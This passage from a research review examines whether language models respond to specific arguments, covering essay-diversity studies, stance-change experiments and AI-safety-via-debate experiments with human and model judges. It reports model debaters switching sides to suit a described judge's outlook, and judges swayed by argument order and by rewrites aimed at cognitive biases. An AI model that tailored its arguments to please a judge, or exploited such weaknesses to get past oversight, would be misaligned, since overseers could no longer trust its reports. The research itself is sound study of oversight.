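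The mathematical results are weaker evidence of how reliable a model would be as a judge. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, which is remarkable for open problems but would be far too low a success rate for a judge. Mathematicians can check a proof and discard it if it fails, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof that a computer can check. Someone who asks a model to rate a philosophical critique has no comparable way to filter out bad ratings.

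## The arguments models write, and whether arguments they read change their position

Each altered puzzle had one famous solution for a model to recall. A debate topic usually has several well-known arguments, so a model might not have a usual reply, and models that do have one might not share it.

### Five models and one essay

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same questions. The study took 1,039 human essays on 195 questions from *Room for Debate*, a former New York Times series that invited several commentators to answer each question, typically in about 350 words. It took another 448 from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*, where writers reply to a lead essay in about 1,150 words.

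Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7) wrote more than 23,000 essays in three conditions:

- *Plain*: the model gets the question and writes one essay, and the researchers repeat this several times.
- *Diverse*: the model writes a whole set of essays at once, with instructions to vary the positions and reasons as much as possible.
- *Guided*: the model gets one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and writes as that person would.

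Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, then summarized each essay's main argument in a sentence and listed its supporting points. It sorted pairs of arguments from the same debate into four classes: equivalent, strong overlap, weak overlap and different. Kim and colleagues counted the first two as a match. Two essays that take the same side for different central reasons overlap only weakly, so they don't match. On a sample of 100 pairs, the model's match decisions agreed with those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

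An argument is *unique* if it matches no other argument in its group. Large groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated what would happen if they drew the same number of arguments, $m$, from each group:

$$
U_m(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \binom{|G|-1-d_i}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{|G|-1}{m-1}
$$

Here $|G|$ is the size of the group and $d_i$ is the number of other arguments that match argument $i$. Each term is the chance that a sample containing argument $i$ contains none of its matches. Suppose nine people write about a question, two of them make the same argument, and $m$ is 5. For either of those two, the chance that the other is missing from the sample is $\binom{7}{4}/\binom{8}{4} = 35/70$, or one half. If five models all make the same argument, every term is 0.

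On the Times questions, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' in the plain condition. On the Boston Review forums the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

One of the Times debates asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Nine people answered it. These are some of the arguments, with the number of people and models that made each:

| Main argument | People (of 9) | Models, plain (of 5) | Models, diverse (of 5) |
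|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but drop the neurotic pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The obsession began in the 19th century, and advertising keeps it going | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Standards of hygiene are cultural, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, not a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are clean in private and careless in public | 0 | 0 | 1 |

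The models have something like a stock position, and it is a sensible one. Across the Times debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched at least one human argument. On yes-or-no questions, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably overstates the difference between human writers and models. The human figure covers every writer, but each model contributed only one representative argument, which leaves out its less typical answers. Newspaper editors also tend to invite contributors who will disagree. And the models were all prompted for essays "grounded in evidence and reasoning", drawing on what a thoughtful, well-informed person would know, which is practically a request for the moderate expert view. Still, these factors seem unlikely to account for a gap of 60 points.

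On the six most recent Boston Review forums, 84.0% of human arguments and 35.6% of model arguments were unique. Some of these forums were published after the training data for three of the models ended, so the models were not just repeating debates they had seen in training.

### Asking for variety

When the models had to produce varied essays, their main arguments became much less repetitive. The share of arguments that were unique within a model's set ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But each model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, the five models covered 73.9% of them. They covered 98.1% of the arguments made by several people and 67.8% of those made by only one person.

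It's hard to say how bad this is without a human comparison. Most human arguments in a debate match nobody else's, so a second panel of nine commentators would presumably miss many of the first panel's arguments too. A more telling result is that different models made some of the same new arguments. Asked whether veganism is good for everyone, all five models produced an essay arguing that it can't be until society makes plant-based food affordable and accessible, a point none of the six human writers had made.

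Essays can also support the same main argument with different points. Kim and colleagues found 16 Times debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument, and compared the supporting points. Among people, 41.0% of these points were unique, compared with 9.1% for the models in the plain condition and 22.9% in the diverse condition. When a model wrote on behalf of several different people in the guided condition, only 18.4% of its points were unique. The people tended to cite something particular, such as flood protection before Hurricane Sandy, whereas the models tended to use points like "Research indicates that..." or call for independent oversight.

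In the same study, the researchers compared essays that argued strongly for opposite sides of 26 yes-or-no debates. On average, 12.7% of the supporting points in a model's essay also appeared in an essay by a model on the other side, compared with 6.5% for people. In a debate about breeding pedigree dogs, for example, model essays on both sides said that judging dogs by their looks causes health problems. The topic can prompt a point like that whichever side the writer is on. However, models also shared more points than people did when they were on the same side (60% to 66%, against 35% to 41%), so much of the difference comes from models being more repetitive in general.

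None of these essays shows that a model ignored an argument, because the plain condition didn't give it one. Someone asked only whether Americans are too clean can do little except give a view on the topic. The Boston Review forums could have been a better test, since the human writers were answering a lead essay. But Kim and colleagues say that in the plain condition the models received only the debate question, and the prompt they print has a place for a question but not for an essay. (Some of their labelling prompts do mention a "prompt or lead essay", so the models may have seen more in some cases.) If the models got only the question, the comparison is uneven, because the people had a particular text to disagree with. Giving models the lead essay, then a version with a different central argument, would show whether their replies change.

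### Counterexamples to a changing definition

A game that philosophy students play is a better test of whether models can respond to specific claims. One player defines a concept, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first player repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it with 20 concepts, such as *friend*, *sandwich* and *to lie*.

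Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple opening definition for each concept. For *game*, it was "an activity done for fun". One model instance then described a case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition, and the two steps repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 filled both roles for 10 rounds, six times per concept. A mixed group of older and weaker models did 50 rounds.

The topic stays the same throughout a chain, but the text the model argues against keeps changing. A model that can only produce the usual counterexample to a concept should therefore do well at first, then fail once the text has been revised to handle that counterexample.

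A counterexample is valid if the definition wrongly includes or excludes the case, and invalid if the definition handles the case correctly or the case is too confused or unrealistic to tell. Five people, the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 of Opus 4.5's counterexamples without knowing which round they came from. On average, they judged 32% valid, while Opus 4.5 judged 60% of the same counterexamples valid.

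Everyone accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy the game, since poker is still a game. They all rejected the case of a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away, which was aimed at a definition of *neighbour* that required "close proximity". Two miles can count as close in the country, so the case would work against a definition that set a fixed short distance, but not against this one.

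The judgments are noisy. Agreement between pairs of human raters was slight to fair, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.10 and 0.38, and Opus 4.5's kappa with the majority verdict was 0.42. But in 96 of the 108 cases where a person and Opus 4.5 disagreed, the person had rejected the counterexample and the model had accepted it.

One counterexample to a definition of *game* was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said that this isn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, partly on the ground that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify such play as a game. Opus 4.5 also quoted specific clauses of the definition in almost all its verdicts, far more often than the people did. So quoting the text is poor evidence that a judge has assessed it well.

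Using a lenient standard, Opus 4.5 judged 69% of its own opening counterexamples valid, 42% to 50% of those in the next two rounds, and 17% to 30% of those in the second half of a chain. In the mixed group, the share judged valid fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds, while the definitions grew from 11 words to 95. Opus 4.5's accuracy ratings for those definitions stopped improving after the second round. Many repairs just added another exception. Showing models the earlier rounds made no real difference.

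Stock counterexamples would produce this pattern, but so could the task itself, which required the model to produce a counterexample every time, even though better definitions have fewer real ones. Drucker and Mahowald suggest something similar for *to lie*, *to consent* and *to know*, which philosophers have written so much about that a model may pick up a good definition from its training text. One could separate the two explanations by testing each failed counterexample against the opening definition. If it would have refuted that definition, the model was probably responding to the concept's usual definition instead of the one it had been given. If it wouldn't have worked against any earlier version, the model more likely failed to find a real counterexample.

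Even so, about a third of the counterexamples in the human sample worked against a specific definition, including some written after several repairs. Opus 4.5 could respond to a particular claim when the task required it, though not reliably.

### Targeted and generic objections

Few studies record whether an objection fits the particular text. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) comes close. A critical question exposes a weakness in an argument. If someone argues that sunscreen isn't needed in May because Dr Smith says so, a critical question might be whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care.

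They collected 220 passages from political debates, radio discussions and online forums, with about 5,000 questions written by Llama 3 70B or built from templates for common types of argument. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question:

- *Useful*: an answer could challenge an argument in the passage.
- *Unhelpful*: the question is valid but unlikely to challenge anything.
- *Invalid*: the question can't challenge the passage, for one of five listed reasons.

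Annotators had to pick one of five reasons for each question they labelled invalid, and two of those reasons are relevant here. One is that the question is "too general and could be applied to any text", and the other is that it brings in ideas that the passage doesn't contain. The second would apply to many stock replies. For example, people discussing sunscreen often ask whether it damages coral reefs, but that question has nothing to do with Dr Smith. Overall, 61% of the questions were useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. A researcher could use the annotators' reasons to count how often a question failed because it was generic.

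A stock reply can still depend on what the argument says. The template question "Is this person an expert?", for example, belongs to one type of argument, the appeal to expert opinion, and someone has to notice that type before asking it.

Models were poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label the questions directly. None scored above 0.1 on Cohen's kappa with the human labels, while two human annotators scored 0.54 with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.57 when it only had to match a new question to one that people had already labelled. This suggests that deciding whether an objection fits was the hard part, though these models date from 2024 and the result may not hold for current ones.

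Yet the winning system in a 2025 competition on the same task used a model to make that decision. In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), one small open model wrote several questions about a passage and another picked the three most useful. Picking the best of several questions may be easier than labelling each one.

Ajjour and colleagues had people rate counterarguments that four models wrote to posts on ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. The raters judged whether each reply opposed the post, was relevant, and made a proper argument. Models without special training for the task were slightly better at opposing a post than at giving good reasons. We would expect this result if the models wrote stock replies, but also if they were weak at arguing. A reply can also oppose a post's conclusion without addressing the reasons behind it.

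### Arguments from an encyclopedia

A model that starts from a stock position might give it up when it reads a good argument. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how much arguments in the prompt change the side a model takes. They used 107 questions from ProCon, an Encyclopedia Britannica website that lists arguments for and against things like school uniforms and drone strikes.

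A model first rewrote each question neutrally. The question was then asked with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, or with equal numbers on both sides. Five models answered all 107 questions. Another four, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, answered ten on which the first five had disagreed. All nine models are from 2024 or 2025.

When given no arguments, the models often answered consistently. In 38.6% of model-question pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. On 21 questions, all five models leaned heavily the same way, and all five always answered that AI is beneficial for society.

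Arguments could shift the models' answers a great deal. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always supported removal after reading arguments in favour, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always took the negative side when it read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. When a single argument in favour was added, it took the negative side 6.7% of the time.

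To compare models, Triedman and Shmatikov give each one an "open-mindedness" score for each question:

$$
\text{OM} = \frac{100}{9} \sum_{c} w_c \, |p_c - p_0| \times
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the majority answer changes} \\
0 & \text{if it does not}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of answers in favour without arguments, and $p_c$ is the share in favour with the arguments in condition $c$. The weight $w_c$ is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for three arguments against one, and 3 for balanced arguments. Average scores on the full set ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten contested questions, Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.6.

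No sensible reader could score near 100, so these scores are not as low as they look. A model might start wholly in favour, always side with the majority of the arguments, and keep its view when they are balanced. It would then change sides in one condition with weight 1 and one with weight 2, scoring $100 \times 3/9$, or about 33. To score higher, it would have to switch when the arguments were balanced or when they supported the view it already held. A high score is therefore not clearly good, and Triedman and Shmatikov do not treat it as such.

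Scores were highest for questions about education and about law and order. Each subject had only 7 to 13 questions, so a few unusual ones could explain the higher scores.

Some of the shifts had little to do with the content of the arguments. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when it saw only the question. Its refusals on political questions largely disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even when there were equal numbers for each side. When Llama 3.1 8B read only arguments against banning TikTok, its support for a ban rose by 12.2%.

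### Arguments that belong to another question

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, checked whether any arguments at all would have the same effect. The study covers 30 historical, political and religious topics, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one view. For example, one question is whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Eastern and Western churches, was a good religious event, and one of the arguments is that it let distinct Christian traditions develop.

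Five open models answered each question with no arguments, with the right arguments, and with arguments taken from another question. These are the percentages of topics on which a model mostly answered "I agree" when the arguments came in a single paragraph:

| Model | No arguments | Right arguments | From another topic in the same class | From a different class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 40 | 10 | 7 |
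| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 47 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 57 | 57 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

(The classes are historical, political and religious.)

Irrelevant arguments made almost no difference to the top three models, so these models weren't just agreeing with whatever the prompt seemed to favour. Mistral and Gemma apparently responded just as well to arguments about something else in the same class as to the right arguments. That would be a remarkable case of judging by topic, but it may be an error in the tables, because both models' figures for agreeing, disagreeing and staying neutral are identical in the two conditions.

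The other versions of the experiment also have problems. In one, the prompt contained a made-up conversation in which the model had already agreed with every argument, so a model might have accepted the conclusion because it was consistent with those replies. In another, the printed example gives the conclusion before the question about it.

Overall, models changed their answers most often on political topics, followed by historical and then religious ones, though the order varied between models and versions. Giving a model more arguments didn't reliably have more effect. Most answers didn't move to the side the arguments supported. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, still disagreed on about half the topics after reading the right arguments.

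### Responding to text and responding to reasons

Neither study compares strong arguments with weak ones on the same topic. Triedman and Shmatikov used only arguments from a respectable source. The swapped arguments in the other study are irrelevant rather than weak. A sentence about the French Revolution doesn't support any view of the Great Schism, and a model can detect the mismatch from the names alone. The results show that some models change position only when the arguments are on the right topic, but not that the quality of those arguments matters.

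There is some reason to doubt that models respond to the quality of the information they read. Both studies cite work from 2024 by Alexander Wan and colleagues on web pages that give conflicting answers to a question. According to Cisneros-Velarde, that work found that models were generally more convinced by pages that included a statement of their relevance to the question, whatever the quality of their information.

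A researcher could run the missing experiment by taking ProCon's arguments for removing statues and writing a flawed version of each with the same length, tone and conclusion. One flawed version might treat a correlation as a cause, and another might support a claim about only one statue but draw a conclusion about all of them. The difference between how far the original and flawed arguments shift a model's stance would be a form of argument sensitivity, measured with stance instead of a score. If both sets shifted the stance equally far, the model would be responding to which side the text was on.

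It isn't clear that a well-informed reader should change position much after reading ProCon's arguments. Most of them are familiar, and a model has probably met them many times in training, so under the LMCA rubric its position should already account for them. A model that goes from an even split to 100% after rereading them isn't weighing new evidence in any ordinary sense, and may instead be treating the prompt as a request to answer from the documents provided, which is often what users want.

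### Where stock replies might come from

Researchers have suggested several causes, and so far all of them are partly guesswork.

The simplest explanation is that models repeat what is common in their training text. The diversity results fit this, since the models recovered nearly all the arguments that several people had made and missed more of the rarer ones. But frequency alone doesn't explain why the plain answers were so uniform. Two of the nine human writers on cleanliness made the moderate argument. If models made arguments about as often as people do, five models would seldom all have that one as their most typical answer. Nine invited writers are a poor sample of the internet, though, so the argument may be more dominant in the training text. Something else probably narrows the range of arguments, even if frequency determines which ones are in it.

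Preference training is a plausible candidate. Developers train models towards answers that people, or reward models built from people's choices, prefer. If those preferences favour common arguments, training would make common arguments more common still. Kim and colleagues tested part of this idea on six automatic evaluators. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument someone else had also made with essays whose main argument was unique. These are the percentages of debates in which the evaluator favoured the shared arguments:

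| Evaluator | Among human essays | Among model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (reward model) | 74.7 | 72.3 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Model judge, general helpfulness | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| Model judge, checklist for each debate | 70.3 | 64.0 |
| Model judge, argument quality | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Reward model for creative writing | 59.3 | 61.8 |

All the results are in the same direction, although the 59.3% could be due to chance. The two general reward models still showed the preference when given only the main argument, so the style of the essays can't fully explain it.

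This shows that such evaluators could push a model towards stock arguments, but not that they did, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which rewards shaped these five models. Common arguments may also be better on average, in which case the evaluators are partly right. Kim and colleagues measured variety, not quality, and warn against assuming that a distinctive argument is a good one. Comparing one model's answers to the same questions before and after preference training would properly test whether the training pushes it towards stock arguments.

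The third suggestion is that safety training makes models reluctant to question accepted ideas. Cooper and colleagues also worried about this, although newer models generally turned out to be better judges. Claude Opus 4's refusals on gun control do look like the result of deliberate training, as Triedman and Shmatikov suspect, but declining to take a side isn't the same as giving the conventional objection. Safety training also seems an unlikely reason for five models to agree about cleanliness, since it isn't a dangerous subject.

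The explanations predict different results in the Aunt Dahlia test. If frequency is the main cause, a model should overrate the failed critique much less when the less familiar "will" replaces "ought". If preference training is the main cause, the model should overrate the original critique less before that training than after it. Safety training would matter mainly where an argument challenges something that developers want models to treat with care, so it would probably have little effect on a test about Bertie's marriage.

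## What debate experiments show about judges

The stance-change studies did not show whether models move towards better arguments. Debate experiments come closer to showing this. When a question has a right answer, one side defends a true claim and the other a false one, so researchers can check whether the judge moves towards the true claim.

### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. A typical experiment has four steps:

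1. Researchers choose a question with two possible answers and assign each answer to a debater. The debaters are often two copies of one model.
2. Each debater writes an opening argument for its answer.
3. In later rounds, each debater reads the other's arguments and replies. Three rounds are common.
4. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In a *simultaneous* debate, neither debater sees the other's argument for the current round. In a *sequential* debate, the second debater reads the first one's latest argument before replying, which gives it an extra chance to attack.

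In *consultancy*, one model, the consultant, argues for an answer without an opponent. The judge can usually question the consultant before accepting or rejecting the answer. Researchers normally have the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

Debate rests on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A debater with a false claim has to keep its story consistent while an opponent looks for the weakest point, whereas one with a true claim can answer challenges with more true statements. A judge who couldn't have found the flaw alone may recognise it once the opponent points it out. But debate only works if the judge follows what the debaters write and doesn't just respond to the topic.

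### Accuracy before and after the debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Sonnet 4 judge debates about science and technology. It picked the right answer 85% of the time before reading the debates and 79% of the time afterward. The debates didn't help, and they may have hurt, though the drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

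A judge's accuracy alone therefore can't show that it used the arguments, because it may have known the answer already. The judge needs a baseline, which is its own accuracy on the same questions without the transcript. If $g$ is the share of all questions on which the judge moves from wrong to right, and $l$ is the share on which it moves from right to wrong, then

$$
A_{\text{after}} = A_{\text{before}} + g - l
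$$

Even this comparison can mislead, since a judge that starts at 85% has little to gain and a lot to lose. It helps to look separately at the questions where the judge's first view was wrong and those where it was right:

$$
\text{correction rate} = \frac{g}{1 - A_{\text{before}}} \qquad\qquad \text{loss rate} = \frac{l}{A_{\text{before}}}
$$

A judge that follows good arguments should have a high correction rate (the share of its wrong answers that it corrects) and a low loss rate (the share of its right answers that it abandons). Both rates are 0 for a judge that ignores the transcript and 0.5 for one that forgets its first view and flips a coin. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 18% of its wrong answers and lost 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell because it started with nearly six times as many right answers as wrong ones.

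Earlier experiments often avoided this problem by hiding evidence from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. The judge couldn't know the answer in advance, so any accuracy above chance had to come from the transcript. Debate made both human and model judges more accurate in this setting. The model judges also favoured longer arguments and answers in certain positions, and the weaker judges became less accurate with more rounds.

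When the evidence is hidden from the judge, the judge may mostly be learning facts from the debaters' quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that on tasks without hidden evidence, such as maths and coding, debate added little compared with asking the judge directly. More recent studies have let the judge see the evidence or have used general-knowledge questions, and some record the judge's view before the debate.

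### Questions without a right answer

Some debates have no correct answer against which to calculate accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first measured the debaters' own views by asking each question five times and then rewording it, and they dropped any question on which a model's view changed with the wording.

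Most of the findings are about models that argue rather than models that judge. Before a sequential debate or a consultancy, a model read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view, then chose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the described judge would prefer. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such character and was instructed to be objective. Debaters won more often when they defended the side they believed.

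Carro and colleagues take the second result as support for the premise that lying is harder, but the judge's own views could also explain it. Models often hold the same views, as the ProCon questions showed, so Claude 3.5 Haiku probably often favoured the side the debater believed already. The study can't separate the two explanations because it measured the debaters' views but not the judge's. Another result makes me-too judging more plausible. When GPT-5-chat compared single arguments, it tended to rate the ones that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, yet the believed side won more debates.

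Claude 3.5 Haiku was also very consistent. In simultaneous debates, it gave 24 verdicts on each question and picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, although the debaters and their arguments varied. If this measures the share of verdicts that went to the side it chose more often, coin flips would score about 58%. In consultancy, with eight verdicts per question, it picked the same side 77.7% of the time, compared with about 64% for coin flips.

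The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. That seems likely, but one side may also have had the better case in every debate on a question, and a careful judge would then have consistently favored that side too. If the questions had right answers, one could check whether the judge kept choosing the same side when that side was wrong.

Older models had a cruder preference. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) corrected for the order and labels of the sides, and found that GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the side arguing for a proposal and GPT-4 towards the side arguing against it. GPT-3.5's lean seemed to grow when it wrote an analysis before its verdict. These models are long out of date, but the result shows that a judge can favour a side for reasons unrelated to the topic.

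### Order, length and presentation

To follow a debate, a judge has to work out which argument answers which. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested this by comparing models' rankings of arguments with those of a formal theory called Quantitative Argumentation Debate, or QuAD. The theory treats a debate as a network in which arguments attack or support each other. In this study, every argument starts with a strength of 0.5. Attackers with strengths $a_i$ lower it, and supporters with strengths $b_j$ raise it:

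$$
s_{\text{attacked}} = 0.5 \prod_i (1 - a_i) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{supported}} = 1 - 0.5 \prod_j (1 - b_j)
$$

An argument with both attackers and supporters gets the average of the two.

Suppose each argument starts with a strength of 0.5. If a position faces one unanswered critique, the position falls to $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. If someone then rebuts the critique, the critique falls to 0.25 and the position recovers to $0.5 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.375$.

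The models were given each debate as a numbered list of arguments, without the links between them. The four main models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are no longer current. With a plain instruction, their rankings barely matched the theory's, with an average rank correlation of 0.11. Adding three worked examples that traced the links step by step raised the average to 0.46 on 19 short debates from an online encyclopedia. On the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the average rose to 0.35, and the models did best on its shortest act.

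Length and position both affected the results. With the plain instruction, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments but 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. The worked examples nearly removed this difference. Across positions, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.31 with the plain instruction and still varied from 0.41 to 0.72 with the worked examples. These figures show where the models' rankings were less accurate, not whether models prefer short or early arguments.

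Llama 3 70B also did worse when the researchers shuffled the arguments but kept every link between them. Even with the worked examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the encyclopedia debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that models rely more on a conversation's natural flow than on its structure. People would probably find a shuffled conversation harder to follow too.

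QuAD is also a limited standard for judging arguments. Because every argument starts with a score of 0.5, a weak attack lowers a position's score as much as a strong one. Either of the Aunt Dahlia critiques would lower the position to 0.25. A model could match QuAD perfectly by identifying which arguments are attacks, without assessing whether any of them succeed.

Presentation can sway people as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. In most versions, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches in one of four styles that appeal to known biases in human judgment. They rewrote the true side and the false side equally often, so a general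 preference for the truth couldn't produce the effect.

The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all four styles, but it wasn't statistically significant for any single style. The rewriting kept the facts of the case the same, but some versions gained a supporting reason as well as new wording.

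Liu and colleagues also used model judges to pre-select the dialogues, keeping a rewritten debate only if at least one of six models moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Without this selection, the average effect of such styles may well be smaller. But people hadn't read the stories and had no earlier view to defend, so the result shows that a verdict can be unreliable even when prior belief doesn't influence it.

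In the study, speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, with the true side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could exist just because two of the stories were easier.

### People who start with the wrong answer

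Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged whether a specific claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and judged it again. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and had access to reference sources. The study covered 121 claims, with 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy.

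Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). The researchers highlight a 15.2-point benefit for people with mainstream beliefs, which is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by only 6.9 points, and most of the remaining difference arose because consultancy lowered it.

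The two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, at about 64% and 62%. Someone with mainstream beliefs can easily be wrong about a narrow claim, such as how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones. A person's first answer is therefore a better measure of whether they began with a wrong view than the group they belong to.

Carro and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, and their human judges were initially wrong more often than right. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, with ten narrower questions about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words.

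In one debate, the true claim was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false claim was that it only funded exploratory research and then gave up. The debater defending the false claim wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," because that side had to argue as if reliable supersonic flight had never been achieved.

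Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people took part in a consultancy, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The published figures from both studies give the following correction and loss rates. The COVID-19 rows cover only people with mainstream beliefs.

| Topic and protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
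| COVID-19, debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both studies, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did, but far fewer people abandoned a right answer under debate. An opponent seems most useful for stopping a judge from being talked out of the truth. This didn't clearly hold for the COVID-19 sceptics, who changed their answers in much the same way under both protocols.

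People responded to more than the presence of disagreement. When a COVID-19 consultant argued against someone's first answer, the person switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. This 24-point difference is similar to argument sensitivity, although the right and wrong consultants were discussing different claims. The wrong consultants also misled people at a high rate.

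Confident people were harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, people who were less than 40% confident in a wrong answer changed it 62% of the time, compared with 33% for those who were more than 70% confident. In the science debates, people who held a false general belief about the topic went from 20% to 44% right on the narrower question, which was still worse than guessing. The improvement wasn't statistically significant for that group on its own.

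After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same general topic. For example, someone who had read about supersonic policy might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 58.4% after the debates, compared with 50.6% for the first questions, but the study was too small to show that the benefit carried over.

### Models that start with the wrong answer

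The same study tested model judges in two ways. In one, the models gave their own answers before and after the debate. The table includes the people for comparison, and its last two columns come from the reported answer changes.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
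| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly overall. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4, the other models corrected their wrong answers about as often as people did, and they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy hardly rose because they had few mistakes to correct. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments, with weaker models, which do not, and so understates how well most of these models corrected their mistakes.

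The counts are small, and they cover even fewer separate questions because each debate appears twice, with the sides in a different order. They show that these models don't always stick to their first view, but they are too small to rank the models.

The three small open models in the study did worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell by about ten points each, though not significantly. The order of the arguments strongly affected some of them. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 42% when it came second. A judge this sensitive to order isn't closely following either the argument or its own prior view. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect in the version of the test used to compare it with these models.

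Rahman and colleagues reported better results for models, but these results are harder to interpret. After COVID-19 debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time with no assigned character and up to 78.5% when it played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Every kind of judge was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because a consultant who defends the wrong answer can leave a judge less accurate than if it had seen no transcript.

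### Beliefs assigned in a prompt

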